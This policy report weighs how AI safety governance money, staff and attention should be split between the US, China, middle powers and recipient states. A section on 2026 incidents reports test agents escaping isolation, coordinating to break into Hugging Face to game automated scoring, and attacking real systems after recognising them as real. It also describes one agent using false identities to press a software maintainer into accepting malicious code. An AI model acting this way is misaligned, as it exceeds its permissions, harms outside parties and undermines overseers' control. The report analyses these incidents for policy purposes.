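# Dividing AI Safety Governance Effort Between Frontier States and the Rest of the World

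## What is being divided, and among which places

AI safety governance is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence through laws, standards, public institutions and agreements between states. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, which reach almost every other country through sale, online access or download. People who want to lower the risk of a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI, therefore have to decide how much effort to put into those two countries and how much into the rest of the world.

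A funder with 10 million dollars might have to choose among four proposals, each of which would use the whole sum. The first would pay for policy staff in Washington, who draft bills and advise Congress and federal agencies. The second would pay for several years of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Fairly few people take part in such meetings on the Chinese side. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose main function at the time was to represent China in international discussions of AI. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. The third proposal would supply engineers and lawyers to Brussels, where officials enforce the European Union's AI Act against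 developers whose models are on the European market. The fourth would protect hospitals, banks and power companies from AI-assisted cyberattacks in a country without a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability).

### Money, people, attention and credibility

Money is the easiest resource to move. A foundation can redirect a grant from Washington to Nairobi within weeks, and the grant keeps its dollar value.

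Skilled people are harder to move than money. Someone who knows how a Senate committee works cannot replace a Mandarin speaker whom Chinese scientists trust, and neither can tell an official in Brussels whether a developer's test results support its claims. If a field has only six qualified candidates, a funder who doubles its budget may mostly raise their salaries.

Diplomatic attention is the time that ministers and senior officials give to a subject, and governments have little of it to spare. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, days before President Trump and President Xi were due to discuss AI in Shenzhen. The American and Chinese governments' emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still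 not working, and communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Asked whether the declaration might affect the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in the sector. Work with allies therefore drew a complaint from the other party to the safety talks, although VOA reports no sign that it delayed them.

Political credibility is officials' willingness to believe that an adviser is competent and has their country's interests at heart. The belief about motives makes credibility hard to divide, because officials in different capitals want different things and can see what a group publishes about its work elsewhere. A group that hosts Chinese scientists may later meet suspicion from congressional staff, and one that has campaigned in Washington for tighter chip controls against China may stop being invited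 to Beijing.

The same loss can happen inside one country. In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates outside the two leading countries should turn from global governance to national interests. According to *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, a Canadian reader's Effective Altruism Forum summary of the essay, advocates who back domestic regulation that puts their own country at some disadvantage for the good of the world lose influence on other questions where they would have been useful, such as national AI strategy and protection against harm. An advocate in Ottawa who supports a rule that hurts Canadian firms may later find that ministers discount their good advice on cyber defence. Budgets don't show this loss, so a funder has to ask about it before paying for the campaign.

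### Frontier states, middle powers and recipient states

Frontier states are those whose companies build the most capable AI systems, at present the United States and China. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* estimates that the two countries together have around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and counts 73 cutting-edge models from them in 2024, compared with 13 from everywhere else.

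A middle power has a substantial economy and some influence over AI, but no frontier developer. Japan and Canada are clear cases, but writers define the group's limits differently. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) offers the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reject a test of economic advancement because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. They instead look for states that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets, as regional rule-makers or in international negotiations. When they scored their jurisdictions on economic, military, diplomatic and other measures, the results ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to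 8.15 for France, with no gap between adjacent scores wider than 0.55, so the scores provide no natural cutoff for the group.

A recipient state has no frontier AI development of its own, and AI systems reach it through sale, online access or download. Every middle power is therefore also a recipient state, and which label is useful depends on what the money is for. Canada acts as a middle power when it tries to change how an American developer tests its models, and as a recipient state when it hardens its own electricity grid. Many recipient states, especially poorer ones, have hardly any influence over developers. AI use also varies widely among recipient states. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.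 Countries with low adoption can still be highly exposed, because attackers abroad can use AI systems against them.

Several states are hard to classify in this scheme, Britain most of all. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Schwab and colleagues put Britain among the states without a frontier developer, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also treats it as a middle power. Another Chatham House paper, on national AI strategies, names Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek as possible partners for states that choose to align with the United States or China, which in effect counts DeepMind as American. But British law applies to DeepMind's researchers and offices in London, so the British government, unlike those of Japan and Canada, has some leverage over a frontier developer.

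France has Mistral AI, which trains and releases general-purpose models, and Canada has Cohere. Schwab and colleagues keep both countries in the middle-power group because, by outside estimates as of July 2026, neither company had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's Senate Bill 53. A study might classify France differently if it used the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

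The Netherlands and Taiwan raise another difficulty because their influence comes from hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits of advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories manufacture many of those chips. The Bennett School (2026), at Cambridge, argues that such positions in the supply chain can give a country leverage far beyond its ordinary diplomatic weight. How much of that leverage the Dutch government could use is disputed, and Leicht discusses this in an interview on the podcast High Variance. In this report, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Taiwan all count as middle powers, but each has a particular asset that an average for the group would hide.

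### Reach, tractability, neglectedness and payoff delay

Reach is the share of a risk that governance in a given place could affect. A ministry in a recipient state can affect how fast local hospitals repair the software flaws that a Californian company's model helps criminals find, but it cannot change how the company trains that model, however good the ministry's staff are. The forum essay *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, on errors in rough calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, warns against multiplying the full size of a problem by an estimate of progress when only part of the problem is open to anyone's influence. It recommends counting only that part.

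Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort changes the outcome. The phrase "given amount" needs care. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, uses a doubling: if direct effort on the problem doubled, what fraction of the remaining problem would it solve? Neglectedness then enters separately, as the amount of effort already present. A doubling is cheap where little money is at work and expensive where there is a lot. The three parts multiply together:

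good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel. Someone who measures tractability per dollar has already accounted for neglectedness, so including it separately would count it twice.

Neglect can mislead in other ways. Work may receive little AI safety funding because it does not succeed, or because people who do not call it AI safety already pay for it, as banks do when they buy cyber defence. The essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that the more other funders share one's values, the less one can infer from a low level of funding, since they would already have funded the best opportunities.

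How a funder draws the boundaries can also skew the comparison. 80,000 Hours notes that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health. "Enforcement of one duty in the AI Act" will therefore tend to score better than "American AI policy" simply because it is narrower, whatever the conditions in Brussels or Washington. A fair comparison would set that duty against one bill in Congress.

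Payoff delay is the time between starting a programme and its first effect on risk. It can overturn a ranking that the other measures support, because a programme can't prevent harm that occurs before it takes effect. In September 2026, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, raised this problem in response to a group of leaders who wanted new international arrangements for AI. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published by cash.ch, reports him saying that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the American government could already hold developers to account under existing law. He objected to the delay, but the agreement might still achieve more once in force.

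### The best overall split and the next dollar

How to divide all the world's effort between places sounds like the same question as where one more dollar would do the most good, given where everyone else's money already is, but the two can have opposite answers. A funder with 10 million dollars normally faces the second question.

The gap between the two comes from diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to weaker ones. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. The invented figures below illustrate the effect.

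| | Frontier states | Recipient states |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, as a share of the whole risk | 60% | 10% |
| Part of the reachable risk that a doubling of effort removes | 5% | 10% |
| Part of the whole risk that a doubling removes | 3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Present yearly spending | $90 million | $10 million |
| Part of the whole risk that an extra $10 million removes | about 0.46 points | 1 point |

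Doubling spending achieves three times as much in frontier states as in recipient states, so under logarithmic returns the best overall split is three dollars in frontier states for every dollar in recipient states. If *s* is what a doubling removes in a place and *x* is what funders spend there, the value of the next dollar is proportional to *s* ÷ *x*, and the best split makes that quotient equal everywhere. Present spending in the example is nine to one, so the funder should give the whole 10 million to recipient states, even while believing that frontier states deserve three quarters of the world's effort. The next dollar does more in frontier states only once spending in recipient states passes 30 million dollars, with frontier spending unchanged.

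Different numbers can reverse the advice, and the smooth curve is an assumption. Returns may increase at a very small scale. For example, a country with no cyber defence team may gain nothing from half an engineer's salary but a good deal from a team of five. Returns must also flatten as work in a place approaches the most it can achieve. A government that sets policy for a whole programme, or a foundation large enough to shift the totals, has to consider the overall split as well as its next grant.

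### Four positions

Four views on how to divide the effort recur in the debate. A single budget can accommodate all four, but they differ on where the next dollar should go.

Some people would concentrate effort on frontier states, because decisions made where developers train AI affect every other country. In July 2025, AI Frontiers described the field's conventional wisdom as the belief that the policies of the United States and perhaps China matter above all else.

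Others want the remaining states to put pressure on frontier developers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing and independent audits.

Others would prepare recipient states for the AI that will reach them, because they think these states can do more about AI's use and effects at home than about its development. Leicht and Ball (2026) hold a related view about middle powers in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

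The remaining position is to build wide agreement, because AI rules need the consent and cooperation of many states to work. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, but not from the United States or China, signed it at its launch.

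## Count where money, staff and institutions are now

A funder has to count present effort before deciding where the next dollar should go. It should count each grant under the government the work aims to influence, rather than the country where the funder is based or the grantee works. If a Californian foundation pays a London institute to advise the US Senate, the grant counts as effort aimed at Washington.

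### Five entries classified by location

Five entries from funders' own websites show how the method works. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce AI risks. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants totaling $1,167,513 for AI policy work by the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, is now called Coefficient Giving.

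The same site lists $2.5 million in general support for GovAI, which researches AI governance and trains people to work in it. It also lists $358,850 for the Forecasting Research Institute for a project on tripwires, which are test results that would signal a dangerous capability. The fifth entry is a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The coalition has 400 members and built a data standard for comparing test results across models and laboratories.

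| Grantee and amount | Funder's home | Where the grantee works | Government it aims to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum, $450,000 | United States | Across borders | None named |
| Safe AI Forum, $1,167,513 | United States | Across borders | None named |
| GovAI, $2,500,000 | United States | London and Washington | Several, including the American and British governments |
| Forecasting Research Institute, $358,850 | United States | United States | None named |
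| EvalEval Coalition, $63,000 | Britain | Online, with the University of Edinburgh among its hosts | Any that tests models; the American testing body has adopted its standard |

The five entries add up to about $4.5 million. Funders with American addresses provide 99 per cent of the money, and 55 per cent goes to an institute with offices in London and Washington. None of it can be assigned wholly to one target government. Five entries are too few to describe the field, but they show how much the geographic split can change depending on whether money is counted by funder, grantee or target government.

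GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) helps to divide its grant by country. It describes research on American export promotion, the US Department of Labor's options for measuring AI's effect on jobs, and the cost of data centres in the United States compared with the United Arab Emirates. GovAI's researchers also wrote about British AI regulation and a labelling duty in the EU AI Act. Much of the remaining work concerned companies' safety policies and did not target a particular government. GovAI ran fellowships in London and Washington in 2025 and planned a larger Washington presence for 2026, so counting by head office would misclassify the whole grant.

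A better rule is to ask each grantee how its staff time divides among governments and split the grant in the same proportions. Money for work not aimed at a particular government goes in a separate column. If a grantee can't say how its time divides, its whole grant goes in that column, because a guess would make the table look more complete without making it more accurate. Most scientist dialogues will go there too, because outsiders don't know which participants brief their governments afterwards.

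### What the largest funders give

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that raises money for AI safety projects, gives totals for 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. The table shows Coefficient and four others that differ in size and remit.

| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure | Geographic remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast | Worldwide, with separate US and international policy teams |
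| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page that Longview later removed | None given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Its published recommendations | None given |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100 million | A job posting from August 2026 | Asia, including China, and Europe |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No annual figure | $10 million | Manifund's estimate | Open to any country |

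The 13 funders' expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, though this counts some money twice where one funder gives to another. Coefficient accounts for 54 per cent of the total. The second-largest funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, at an estimated $250 million.

These figures vary a good deal in quality. Manifund reached the $409 million by adding two public lists, which show $324.3 million from Coefficient's fund for transformative AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85 million probably went to work on risks other than AI. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised 50 million euros for GTR over three to seven years, or about 7 to 17 million euros a year. Longview now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

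Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. The $1 billion is therefore for AI, although Manifund describes it in one place as money for catastrophic risks. It is less clear whether the total includes policy grants, because Coefficient's description doesn't mention them.

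The billion dollars is also a total of commitments, many of which last several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may resist it, received more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three. Coefficient also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These three grants come to about $298 million, close to a third of the billion, and none of them pays for advice to a particular government. Counting the whole billion as American governance spending would greatly overstate how much governance work is funded in Washington.

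The public database understates the total as well. Manifund notes that it omits the Resolution and Redwood grants and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The three omissions total at least $240 million, about as much as the database shows for Coefficient's transformative AI fund in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants on AI resilience, but it had published no list of recipients by November.

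Astralis is the only one of the 13 whose remit Manifund describes by region, and its planned $100 million is about 5 per cent of the combined total. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI. But part of its budget goes to cooperation with China, so even this sum can't all be counted as funding for the rest of the world.

Money from Astralis or GTR may still achieve things in Brussels that money from San Francisco can't. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in delivering services, because officials and opponents look at who pays an advocate. A group working on European policy therefore benefits from having recognisably European funders. Many of Coefficient's main grantees also don't want most of their income to come from one source,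 so each dollar they raise elsewhere can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient's money and is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it wrote this, but the reasoning is sound.

There are fewer independent sources of money than there are funders. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside $34 million from Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original backer. A grantee that takes money from both Coefficient and the fund may therefore depend heavily on one family.

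### Coefficient's two policy teams

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving separated its work on American AI policy from its work on AI policy elsewhere. Coefficient's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, would oversee US AI policy and build a team for it. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the American portfolio as part of a wider team, renamed his group "AI Governance & International Policy". His staff may still make some American grants, but Coefficient hopes Watney will eventually take over all of them.

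The division gives American policy a senior manager with his own recruitment drive. Muehlhauser's team covers policy in every other country, along with subjects not tied to any country, such as ways to verify agreements. The announcement includes no budget for either side. Separate totals would help, but they still wouldn't show the split between the United States and everywhere else, because Watney also oversees a fund for economic growth and housing. The "international" total could also include work on China.

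Some months before the division, Muehlhauser's team listed policy development, advice and advocacy in many important countries among the activities for which it received too few promising applications. To fill such a gap, the team would work out what organisation was needed, find someone who could start it, and persuade that person to take the money. The team thought this method worked, but that it was slow and took a lot of staff time.

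### Money, applicants or grantmakers' time

There is evidence that a shortage of capable applicants limits policy work in places like Jakarta and São Paulo, and also evidence that a shortage of money does. If applicants are the limit, another million dollars will go unspent until someone finds a founder, but if money is, it will pay to hire people who are already waiting.

Coefficient Giving sees the supply of people as the main constraint on progress. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of AI safety organisations that opened in September 2026, states that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". Successful founders can start with $200,000 to $2 million, and grants for established projects can exceed $200 million. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) adds that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or practically built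 the organisation themselves.

Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a small grant programme it houses, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, an average of about $30,000 each. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing.

Japan has the same problem on a national scale. Koskinen, in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, estimates that Japanese AI safety organisations, excluding the government's institute, need about $2.1 million more. He thinks this would let them hire around 35 researchers and ten other staff in 2027. Most of the groups run on volunteers. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications this year and won only tiny grants for event venues. He knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent research for six months, found no funding and left the field. A conference that began in Tokyo moved to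 Oxford in 2026.

Koskinen discloses at the outset that he is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, one of the organisations that would benefit. His cost comparison is fairly easy to check. He estimates that a mid-career researcher in Japan costs about $60,000 a year including overheads, against $105,000 to $140,000 for an entry-level one in the United States. The forecast that 45 new people would work effectively within a year is much less certain. Most of them would be researchers, so the money would raise spending in Japan without necessarily increasing the effort aimed at the Japanese government.

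Others in Tokyo's AI safety community doubt that money should come first. They think Japan lacks a strategy, meaning a problem its institutions are known for working on, whereas Singapore has chosen to focus on testing and verifying AI systems. A researcher with offers elsewhere may care where a career in Tokyo would lead as well as what it pays. But volunteers can hardly develop that strategy in their spare time. Koskinen says nobody he knows wants to spend months lobbying the Cabinet Office unpaid, though several people would do it for a salary.

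A shortage of grantmakers' time explains why a funder with a billion dollars can complain of too few applicants while applicants in Tokyo complain of too little money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has 75 staff working on AI, including a share of support staff, which would put its expected giving this year at about $13 million per person. Koskinen puts the bare minimum for removing his groups' operational bottlenecks at $426,000, or roughly $43,000 for each of about ten organisations. To grant that sum, a grantmaker would have to spend weeks investigating ten unfamiliar groups in another language, and could use the same weeks to make a grant a hundred times larger.

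The terms of large grants fit the same pattern. *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient's notice for an AI governance call that closed in January 2026, invited applicants from any country but warned that charities outside the United States might face extra checks. Typical grants were $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient has made grants as small as $12,000, so a small Japanese group could be funded, but it would have to compete for attention with much larger proposals.

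Koskinen proposes a Japanese non-profit that would take one large grant and pass it on in smaller ones. The large funder would investigate only once, and people who speak Japanese would choose the recipients. A small community might end up funding its own friends. A funder could limit that risk by giving outsiders a share of the decisions and releasing the second year's money only after seeing what the first year's money had paid for.

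In other countries, a funder can find out whether the limit is money or suitable people before committing much money. It can offer a few salaries of 12 months or more and see who applies. If good people apply, money was the limit. If nobody suitable applies, the country needs a founder search or several years of training, and a larger budget will achieve little at first.

### What governments spend through AI safety institutes

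Governments contribute their own staff and money, much of it through AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test models or study their risks. When comparing institutes, access to models matters as much as budget and staff, because an institute with plenty of engineers can still need a company's permission to test its models.

Japan's institute shows that a budget can be a poor guide to capacity. According to J-AISI (2026), the institute was founded in February 2024, involves 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, and has a secretariat inside the government's information technology agency. Koskinen reports that it had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also hold other posts, and that its funding rose from 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. The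 staff and funding figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the institute has about $1.8 million per staff member, far more than salaries could use.

J-AISI has a near-term target of 60 staff. According to Koskinen, the prime minister has given an instruction to aim for about 200, the scale of the British institute. Many of J-AISI's staff are on loan from companies and ministries. So far it has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), but no evaluation of a frontier model, and it makes no grants. Japan's AI law contains no penalties. The institute works with Anthropic under a memorandum of cooperation. Filling the institute's existing posts would add more to its capacity than doubling its budget again.

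The British institute has gone further with testing. It examines frontier models before release, although no British statute requires developers to provide them. Founders Pledge warns that political support for maintaining the institute has weakened. Some of its resources come from outside government. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders among the backers of the institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than 27 million pounds. Adding the fund to both public and private totals would count it twice.

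The European Union relies on legal powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, but the office needs engineers who can use that access. South Korea's institute tests every model in a state-backed national competition every six months, according to its staff. This gives it regular practice on Korean systems but no right to test American ones. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the government's standards agency and has adopted the EvalEval data format.

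Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the institutes in the United States, Britain and other countries have struggled to keep staff. He gave this as a reason for philanthropists to fund experts outside government, whom officials can later hire. These philanthropists may also be drawing people away from the institutes by paying better.

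The institutes' international network, which Britain coordinates, has ten members: the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. J-AISI's list includes only one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. Membership is a poor guide to capacity. India is absent, although its government announced an institute in January 2025, and membership does not show that a member has engineers who can test a model.

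Japan's figures can't be used to rank the other institutes. For Britain, the United States, the EU AI Office, Singapore, South Korea, India and Kenya, a funder should take budgets and staff numbers from each government's current papers and make them comparable by separating one-off supplementary budgets from annual spending, and borrowed or part-time staff from permanent staff. The funder should also check whether each institute can compel access to a model and whether it may publish its findings, because a small office with both powers may be more useful than a large one that depends on developers' goodwill.

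### A range for each government

None of these funders publishes its spending by target government. Manifund's Trace database, which covers $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants, doesn't either, since it sorts grants only by funder, recipient and cause. There is therefore no reliable figure for how much AI safety governance money is spent on work aimed at the United States, China or other countries. It is commonly believed, and plausible, that most of it is spent on work aimed at Washington, but a list of American funders and grantees can't confirm this because American organizations may also work on other countries' policies.

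There is much stronger evidence that money is concentrated in one funder. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, more than three times what Astralis plans to move in the whole year. One decision by Coefficient Giving could double or halve the money available for policy in a middle power, so totals need to be dated and rechecked before a large grant. Published totals can change too, as when the Survival and Flourishing Fund cut the total for its main 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it.

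A funder can still estimate a range for the missing split. For each government, the low estimate counts only grants that clearly target it, and the high estimate adds every grant that might. The range will be wide at first, but a few large grants account for much of the money, so asking the ten biggest governance grantees how their staff time divides would probably narrow it more than months of sorting small grants. The funder can skip asking them if it would make the same choice between a proposal in Washington and one in Nairobi at either end of the range.

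## Decide how much weight to give misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example by breaking into a hospital's network. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Governments differ in how well they can prevent each, so which danger a funder thinks is larger affects where it should spend. A funder who fears misalignment most will tend to favour work aimed at the US and Chinese governments, while one who fears misuse most has more reason to spend in other countries.

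### From cause to harm

Misalignment starts in training, which rewards a model for scoring well on tasks, sometimes in ways its developer did not want. The developer then uses the model internally for research and testing, and may later release it to customers. Operators lose control if the model acts against their wishes and they can't stop it in time.

Misuse requires an attacker who has access to a capable model and intends to do harm. A biological attacker also needs materials, and a hacker needs a vulnerable target. The damage then depends on how well defenders respond, for example how fast a health agency detects an outbreak or a bank restores its systems.

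| Step | What could prevent the harm | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: training | Changing what training rewards, testing for unintended behaviour | The developer and its government |
| Misalignment: internal use | Isolating and monitoring the model, reporting incidents | The developer, its government and any outside testers it admits |
| Misalignment: release | Testing before sale, conditions on use | The developer, its government and the governments of large markets |
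| Misalignment: loss of control | Shutting the system down, repairing the computers it has entered | The developer, data centre owners and the owners of affected computers in any country |
| Misuse: access | Refusing dangerous requests, checking customers, limiting release | The developer and its government |
| Misuse: intent | Policing, intelligence work, deterrence | Every government |
| Misuse: materials or targets | Screening orders for dangerous DNA, repairing software flaws | Suppliers and their governments, and the owners of possible targets everywhere |
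| Misuse: defence | Detecting attacks, treating the sick, restoring services | Every government, and the organisations under attack |

A frontier developer and its government can act at every step leading to harm from a misaligned system. Other governments have little say before release, and a small country's government may have none until a system is already causing trouble on its networks. With misuse, developers mainly control access to the system, while police forces, laboratories, hospitals and power companies across the world control the other steps.

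Counting rows would exaggerate the difference, because some steps are worth more than others. A developer that blocks a dangerous request protects people in every country, whereas a hospital that repairs its software mostly protects its own patients.

Neither kind of protection is enough alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends layers of restricted access, screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. The article also describes Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain can therefore pay for defences against misuse at home, but it still wants frontier developers involved.

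### The agent incidents of 2026

The most detailed recent evidence on misalignment comes from tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

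METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

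OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. According to its technical report, an internal team saw in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later.

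A recipient state could not have done anything about the model's training or internal use, because nobody outside OpenAI could buy the model. A government with authority over OpenAI could have required live monitoring or quick reports of agents escaping their limits. The incident therefore strengthens the case for work in frontier states on internal use.

The attack is weaker evidence that AI systems will try to escape human control permanently. The break-in was real, but the agents committed it to cheat on a test. Many of the test's tasks had no solution that followed the rules. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scoring worked.

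METR's investigation also had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of activity. They couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had played a smaller part in the attack. METR found errors in those agents' analysis and could not rule out deception. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said it had noted every removal that was important to its conclusions.

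OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

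That description is only partly convincing. In all four runs of Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, its reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but it carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that three incidents can't establish a trend towards better behaviour.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

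In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters and given the agents no specific instruction against targeting people. Faulty prompts made the challenge look impossible in some runs, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve it. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the 10 runs were not 10 independent failures.

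AISI's 10 in 122 and Anthropic's six in 141,006 aren't comparable, because AISI counted runs of one difficult challenge with an open connection, while Anthropic searched a wide range of tests in which a connection was possible. Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test by a factor of more than 100. The three disclosures should raise a funder's confidence that misaligned behaviour occurs inside developers and testing bodies, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

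### Novices, spies and simulated networks

For misuse, the best experiment on whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

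Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

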